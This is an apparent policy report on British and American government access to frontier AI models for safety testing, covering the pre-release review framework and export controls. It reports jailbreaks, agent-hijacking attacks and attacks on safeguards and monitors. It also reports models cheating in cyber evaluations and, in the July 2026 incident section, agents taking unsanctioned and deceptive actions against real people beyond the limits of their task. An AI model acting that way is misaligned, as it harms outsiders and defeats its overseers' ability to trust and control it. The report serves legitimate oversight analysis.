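Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, asked whether AISI could remain objective about a company that had become its research partner. Isaac did not answer directly, but said that the research agreement was separate from other dealings with AISI, that it covered future questions instead of current models, and that neither side was paying the other. Companies pay for some of AISI's other work. In February 2026 OpenAI promised about £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project,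 which funds research on keeping AI under human control, and Microsoft promised a further sum, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The money supports grants for projects in eight countries, which is less worrying than if it paid the testers. Still, AISI now relies on the same few companies for models, research partners and part of a grant programme, so it has much to lose from a dispute with any of them.

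### What AISI has learned

This does not seem to have made the testers timid. The Star reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Members of the team that attacks safeguards, including its leader, Xander Davies, needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team gives its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the flaw and reports back, so staff also see how developers respond to failures.

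AISI's testers also get more access than an ordinary customer would. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* refers to "deep system access" that developers provided for tests of their safeguards in 2025. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Such work builds the ability to judge a developer's safety claims, because testers can try to defeat the protection instead of reading a description of it.

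When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its results six days after the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated cyberattack, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks. AISI staff have also found models cheating in all of the institute's evaluations of cyber capability, and have shown that a model's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power.

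It is harder to tell how much AISI knows about how developers build models. AISI claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that AISI researchers receive no information about how top models are trained and created. Both could be roughly true if developers discuss their general approach but keep their methods and data to themselves. However, AISI has an interest in impressing potential recruits, and the memoranda do not oblige companies to explain their training.

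### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The target was Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the attacker to find, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network without one, so a model would have to discover a path that its designers had missed.

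OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of the runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
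| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the range to last much longer.

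Some conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Twelve successes in a row could also come from a true success rate a little below 80 per cent. None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the difference between it and the newer models is the most informative part of the result.

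The test was directly relevant to a rating that OpenAI had given its own models. Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met either condition, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating at launch in November. AISI concluded that its results supported the rating for both models.

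Zero Energy is good evidence on the condition about hardened targets, because the models had to find their own way through a well-secured network. It is much weaker evidence on the other condition, which concerns "many" real critical systems, because it simulates only one company. OpenAI wrote the definition and had already chosen the more serious rating. AISI's agreement with that rating shows outsiders that OpenAI was not exaggerating, but it doesn't show what would happen if AISI judged a model more dangerous than its developer did. AISI has no power to change a rating or stop a release.

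AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, far less than the 20 business days in the European code of practice. Four days were enough for this purpose because the range was already built and many runs can take place at once. The same four days would have been useless to a government that still had to build a range. AISI published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's launch.

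### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AI agents in a cyber test had been acting on the live internet, beyond the limits of their task. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a challenge in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, some of them deceptive, aimed at real people and organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

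Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved such behaviour, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These figures don't reliably measure how often either model would do this, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and agents in later runs used what an earlier one had left behind. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

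No agent broke out of the test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, both common choices in such tests. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear solvable only by going beyond its intended scope. Other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, though nobody had specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI had earlier judged the risk of internet access acceptable and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

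The team shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had already been going on for up to three days. General network monitoring caught it, because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. AISI admits in its report that in several cases only individual people's vigilance prevented a worse outcome. It is hard to believe that a government agency would describe its own mistakes at length to promote developers' products, though some commentators suspected that the recent incidents were publicity of this kind, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

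The incident shows that a government which receives reduced-safeguard models must also contain them. The danger came from the model's own actions during a legitimate test by authorised testers. None of the seven security risks in RUSI's matrix quite covers this, since nobody stole the model or misused a password. Developers have had the same problem, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face that month, so keeping such models away from governments would not remove the danger.

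AISI responded by requiring a specific justification for internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It also planned an outside review by METR. AISI had already published two studies that drew on the failure. The first, in September, was a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The second, in October, investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

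### Whether access should be a legal duty

Parliament has had trouble finding out how well the voluntary system works. After Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to Gemini 3, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in January 2026 that the government would give no "running commentary" on the models AISI was testing or could access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

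Some secrecy is fair, since news of a test could reveal a developer's release plans and unrepaired weaknesses. But this applies mainly to unreleased models, and the question was about models already on the market. Without an answer, the public can't tell whether AISI examined a model without publishing the results or never saw it. Narayan was more forthcoming on 8 July. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the minister told Parliament that AISI received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The list, as eWeek reported it, did not include xAI or Meta.

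That gap is the main argument for a law. Sunak, who created the institute, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but AISI can examine only what they choose to share. A voluntary system works best with companies that already want to cooperate, and any of them may change its mind if a test threatens a launch. A legal duty could cover every developer that sells in Britain and set a minimum period for testing. It could also entitle AISI to a version with reduced safeguards, so staff wouldn't have to negotiate for it each time.

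A statute would be hard to write. eWeek points out that Parliament would have to decide whether the duty applied to the model alone or to an agent with tools, passwords and network access, which can do far more. The rules might be out of date within months, and companies might supply only what the law required. AISI relies on goodwill to attack companies' internal monitors and discuss their unreleased research, and that cooperation would be hard to require by law. A law could set a minimum level of model access and leave research to voluntary agreements, which would preserve some of that goodwill. After July, it would also need to set standards for the testers' own security.

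Narayan defended the voluntary approach in July but accepted that legislation might eventually become part of government policy. In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since indicated that countries should first agree on international principles, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a compact that includes independent checks on AI and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

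For now, AISI's access depends on the companies' consent. A British law would not end AISI's dependence on Washington, because most of the developers are American and the US government has already asked for models to be withheld from AISI.

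## American testing agreements and the 2026 pre-release review

The US government first gained access to frontier models on terms much like Britain's. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release. It would also work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements.

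These agreements built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. The agreements stayed in place, but the Commerce Department renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five.

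The purpose of the agreements changed between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 announcement was about safety risks and ways to reduce them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) emphasises national security, and one of its stated aims is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". A new administration was therefore able to change what the testers looked for, with the companies' consent. The 2026 announcement doesn't explain which terms changed.

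### What CAISI receives and what it has found

According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This does not mean that CAISI has a right to such versions, and a developer can presumably still refuse to provide one. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not been released. The total includes tests both before and after release, and NIST does not break it down by length or depth, so a two-day check may count the same as a two-month study.

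The agreements also support testing in classified environments. There the government can ask questions it would not want a developer's staff to see in the logs, such as whether a model can fill a gap in a nuclear weapon design. It can then compare the answers with secret knowledge the developer lacks. NIST's announcement does not specify whether the model runs on the government's machines or the developer's.

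Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give CAISI regular feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. This spreads some of the expertise beyond one small office.

The best public evidence that the testers have learned something comes from the companies. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI got around those protections by adding an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed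 the flaws within one business day.

That month, Anthropic gave a similar account of work by CAISI and AISI. It had provided their testers with prototypes and details of how its safeguards worked. The testers got past its filters by disguising harmful requests with ciphers, among other methods. They also found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats safeguards across many requests. Anthropic responded by redesigning part of its safeguards rather than just blocking that technique.

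Both companies chose which findings to disclose, and both had reason to present the partnership as a success. But CAISI had shown OpenAI's engineers that they were wrong about their own product, which takes the ability to judge a developer's safety claims. The findings are weaker evidence of whether officials understand how the companies train their models or what they will build next.

CAISI does this work on very little money. It ran 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, about two a month, and the three new agreements will add to the load. IFP puts its 2026 budget at $15 million. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would employ 50 people and leave nothing for computing power. CAISI also has to test foreign models, write guidance and act as industry's main contact in government. On that budget, it can probably rerun established tests on each new model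 and borrow experts from other agencies. It would most likely cut back on designing new tests and studying developers' methods, although that work would teach its staff more.

### Executive Order 14409

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House began planning a broader review. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models, but no power to block them. Axios' *Scoop* (20 May 2026) reported that a draft order would have asked developers for access at least 90 days before public release. Trump did not sign that version, but on 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, whose text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

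The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review, in consultation with several White House offices and NIST. It would work like this:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measure how good a model is at cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that description. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts signals intelligence, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
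3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director sets the threshold or applies it to individual models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reads it to mean that the director decides which models are covered.

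The order counts the 30 days in the third step back from the release to partners, not from the public release, as news reports often say. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 22 October, the government could receive it on 1 September, 51 days before the public. Under the May draft, it would have had the model by 24 July. The final order therefore gives the government less time than the draft did, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the two headline numbers. However, "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply.

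The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order does not mention CAISI, and CAISI's parent, NIST, is only one of the bodies consulted. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian one, decides which models are covered. The NSA knows far more than NIST about real cyberattacks, so there is a good case for involving it. But if the NSA does most of the testing, it will also develop most of the expertise, and much of that will be hard to share.

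The order separately creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for finding and repairing software flaws. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questions the Treasury's lead because much of the government's cyber expertise is in agencies that have only a consulting role in the clearinghouse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and does not make clear what resources the agencies will have for the benchmark. The order does expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists, which could help if the agencies can pay them.

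Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The order cites no statute that would allow one. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

The government influenced releases before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export directive led Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline. Less than two weeks later, two White House bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American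 AI company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI had already shown the government what the model could do. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like" and they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, discussed the launch with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted confirmation that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. By this stage, officials were using what they knew about the model to decide whether it was ready for customers.

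OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the strongest version, Sol, did not reach the Critical level for cyber capability under OpenAI's own safety framework. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but it had not produced a complete working attack without help. Although OpenAI was following the government access process, it objected to this kind of process becoming the default because it kept the best tools from customers, including people who defend computer networks.

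AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that about 20 customers received the model at first and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI, however, wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

Records that later emerged in a lawsuit support the stronger description. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises a government index of 28 messages to AI companies, the earliest dated 25 June. The messages identify trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release, and the government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists. Companies apparently submitted lists, and officials replied with the names they had cleared. The index does not name the models, so some of the June messages may concern Anthropic's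 Mythos 5, which the government allowed back to a small group on the day of OpenAI's preview. The latest message is dated 17 September, which suggests that clearing customers had become routine.

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the Commerce Department cleared the model for wide release on 8 July. The restriction had lasted 12 days, a short delay by the standards of most regulated industries. But OpenAI had planned an open launch and had to wait until officials were satisfied, under a procedure that no public rule described.

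### A seven-page framework that outsiders can't read

The agencies finished the framework around their 1 August deadline. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The administration planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

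Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) give similar accounts of some leaked terms, based on unnamed sources. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. Officials from several offices carry out the review, and they reportedly asked companies for versions as close as possible to the ones being launched. Testing near-final versions makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get, but officials see little of a model's development and the developer has less time to fix any problem they find.

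The most surprising term concerns the developers' own staff. During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and keep detailed logs of who used it. Such logs normally track outside testers, at the developers' request. The government may want to prevent theft, since an unreleased model is valuable and an employee could help someone steal it. The rule would also give officials some influence over internal use, which most existing proposals for AI oversight do not address.

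Limiting staff use of a model during the review could seriously disrupt developers' work. They use unreleased models to write code and do research, and their safety teams need access to fix whatever problems the reviewers find. A 30-day ban on all staff use would delay that work, while a rule that only people with a good reason may use the model would add little to ordinary security practice. The leaked accounts support only the word "limited", which could mean either.

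Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation that litigates against abuses of executive power, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis. Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then narrowed the request to the most important documents.

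The government refused to release any of those records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. The letter, dated 30 October, covers 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a May draft of an executive order, which the government identified as the record on the legal authority for the review. The rest are the messages about trusted partners.

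The government's reasons include national security, confidential business information and legal advice to the president. Some of these are plausible, since a customer list is commercially sensitive and a list of organisations holding a powerful hacking tool would be useful to spies. It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework need protection when the government has already explained them to several private companies.

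### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but contends that the steps together amount to one. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the company may release it. Other companies can see from the export directive against Anthropic what may happen if they refuse. Because outsiders cannot see the rules, a president could delay a company's release out of spite or give a political ally early access to a model before an election.

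*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The president's opponents are not the only ones making this criticism. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that appeared likely to be more burdensome than Biden's approach. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already called the action against Anthropic the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release.

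The case for the order starts with its narrow text, which concerns one kind of ability, asks for a short period of access and disclaims any licensing requirement. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations called it a good start that needed more robust policy to follow. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rules out licensing but creates a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which any sensible form of oversight would need. It considers this a stronger foundation than Biden's order.

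That is an advantage over the improvised response to Mythos in April. CAISI could already measure models' abilities, but measuring ability doesn't establish how much is too much. With a fixed threshold, officials would have to apply the same test to every company, which would make favouritism harder. The leaked terms are discouraging because they leave "national security risk" undefined, which gives officials a lot of discretion. Officials may have a precise threshold that they haven't shared, but then companies can't prepare for it or tell whether officials applied it fairly.

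Conner's account of the threat also needs some qualification, because Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's models went offline. Fear of the same treatment therefore can't be the whole explanation for OpenAI's cooperation. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

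The charge that the review amounts to licensing is mostly right for GPT-5.6. OpenAI presented its model, officials tested it, the government cleared a list of early customers, and a department gave permission for the wide launch. But OpenAI had no legal duty to obtain that permission, and the process lacked the safeguards that usually accompany such a duty, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Just Security expected the courts to stop any permit system that had no plausible legal basis. The review's informality makes it lawful but also hard to contest, because a company that has agreed to a request has little to challenge in court and will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

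The continuing messages about trusted partners show that officials still had a say in early access after the framework was finished. That is different from deciding when a model launches publicly, and it does not mean that every later model has needed permission.

### Who gets to learn from the review

A classified benchmark can still build state expertise, since the people who run it will learn a great deal. But Congress, which would have to write any law on the subject, has lacked basic facts. Classification alone doesn't stop members from being briefed, yet several senators had to write to the administration in August to ask about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, wants the work done by an agency that people can see and question.

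Secrecy prevents outside scientists from finding mistakes. AISI disclosed the set-up error in its Zero Energy test, so readers can take it into account. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar fault, only people with clearances could notice it, and a wrong result might delay a harmless model or allow a dangerous one to be released. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling".

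Smaller developers have a commercial complaint as well. Companies that attended the August briefing can plan their next launch around the review, while those that were not invited have to guess. Some companies that work with open-weight models told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit one. They worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, although developers of open models also avoid the delay because the framework excludes them. Officials also learn less because the excluded models include the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. CAISI can download and test those without anyone's permission, but only once they are public.

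The test questions should stay secret because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but using a public measure of computing power or ability to let developers know whether they face a review. The government could also publish the review's time limits, the officials responsible and the number of models they have examined. This information would not help an attacker, but it would let Congress judge whether the agencies have enough staff.

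### The White House accord and outside auditors

The administration has since added a different source of information through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and a group of AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

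The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December may lack the skills that the standards require. Because the companies do the hiring, an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, as in financial auditing.

Auditors can still find problems that CAISI's testers would miss, such as a company letting too many employees copy its weights or managers overruling the safety team before a launch. They can check the company's records and interview its staff. Audits therefore let a government learn whether companies follow their own procedures without employing many specialists itself.

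But knowledge of this kind doesn't automatically become state expertise. If an auditor reports only that a company's monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to leave its test environment, a government official can't tell whether the auditor tried 500 escape methods or only read the company's manual. To judge the work, the official needs to know how such monitors fail, which people mostly learn by attacking them. A government that relies on auditors because it lacks staff with that experience will also struggle to recognise a bad audit.

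Bank supervisors deal with a similar problem by employing their own examiners as well as using auditors' reports. CAISI staff could join some of the audits, obtain the auditors' working papers and repeat a sample of their tests. Huawei's centre in Banbury is a useful precedent, because the company paid for the work but British officials chose what the inspectors examined and received the findings directly. A similar arrangement would teach officials much more than a certificate would, but CAISI would need more staff to take part.

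## How Washington gained a say over other governments' access

Until 12 June 2026, a foreign government that wanted to test an American model mainly needed the developer's agreement. That day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it must apply for a licence before supplying Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person "wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg, 2026). The directive made no exception for allied governments. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models.

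### The June directive

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on public sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

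In the letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Accounts differ on what happened in the days before the letter. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, but an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause.

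Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted to resume selling its product. But the comparison was the right one, because a way around the safeguards is dangerous only if it gives an attacker something that other tools don't.

It is unclear how much the government's own experts contributed to the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick may have consulted CAISI, which is in the same department. But Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

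The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, because names and payment cards don't prove citizenship and one company's account may serve staff from many countries. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company switched off both models for all users that evening, including Americans.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, came back first. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list covered more than 100 American institutions. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the model without a licence, but AISI's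 testers in London still needed one. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Lutnick had reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other organisations, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5, so officials kept their influence over foreign access after giving up the legal power that had secured it. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people told CNBC in mid-July that the administration was now deciding who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

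American officials also gained better access of their own from the episode. Anthropic promised them earlier access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work beside government evaluators, computing power for government research, and its threat reports before publication. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

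Britain gained nothing comparable. Downing Street officials spent the weekend after the directive asking the White House for an exemption, shortly before Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was due to meet Trump at a G7 summit. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Narayan, the AI minister, complained that Britain had lost access to the world's most advanced AI through "a decision taken in another country" (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*).

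### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls cover physical goods, software and technical knowledge. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. These rules fit AI models badly. When a tester in London sends a question to a model running on a computer in Virginia, the answer goes to London but the weights stay in Virginia. The directive applies only if sending that answer counts as exporting or releasing the model.

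*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls this reading "a considerable stretch". In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that the department took the same view of remote access in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which were still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, presumably because its sponsors thought the department did not already have it.

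The department's best argument is probably the risk of distillation. If someone can reproduce much of a model by training another on its answers, giving access to the model begins to resemble transferring it. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. The comparison is persuasive for a customer who sends a few hundred prompts and less so for one who sends millions. But a limit on queries would address distillation without cutting off every foreigner.

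The letter's two stated legal grounds are also doubtful. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert quoted by Reuters said the department had never used it before. The second is a rule on military intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about such users, but finds no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

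Washington would have a stronger legal case for restricting access if a foreign government asked for the weights. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. The access that would teach AISI the most is therefore also the easiest for the United States to forbid. But if a government already had a copy of the weights on its own computers, the United States would find it much harder to cut off access.

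These doubts were of little practical help to Britain. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic thought the directive was wrong but obeyed it within hours because of the threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in the letter. A foreign government would be in a weaker position than either company, because it would have to sue its ally in an American court over access that the developer had never been obliged to give.

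### The September request

The next intervention did not rely on export law. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American bodies had received it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) says the company declined to submit it. Anthropic gave no reason.

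AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access. The government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Financial Times reported that British officials privately feared American developers were turning protectionist.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, as Reuters also reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold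 Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

If so, the administration had not always enforced it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists AISI and the US government among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. It is also unclear when the cyber director's office made its request. Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, or because it guessed what the White House wanted. For about two weeks, commentators had treated the decision as the company's own.

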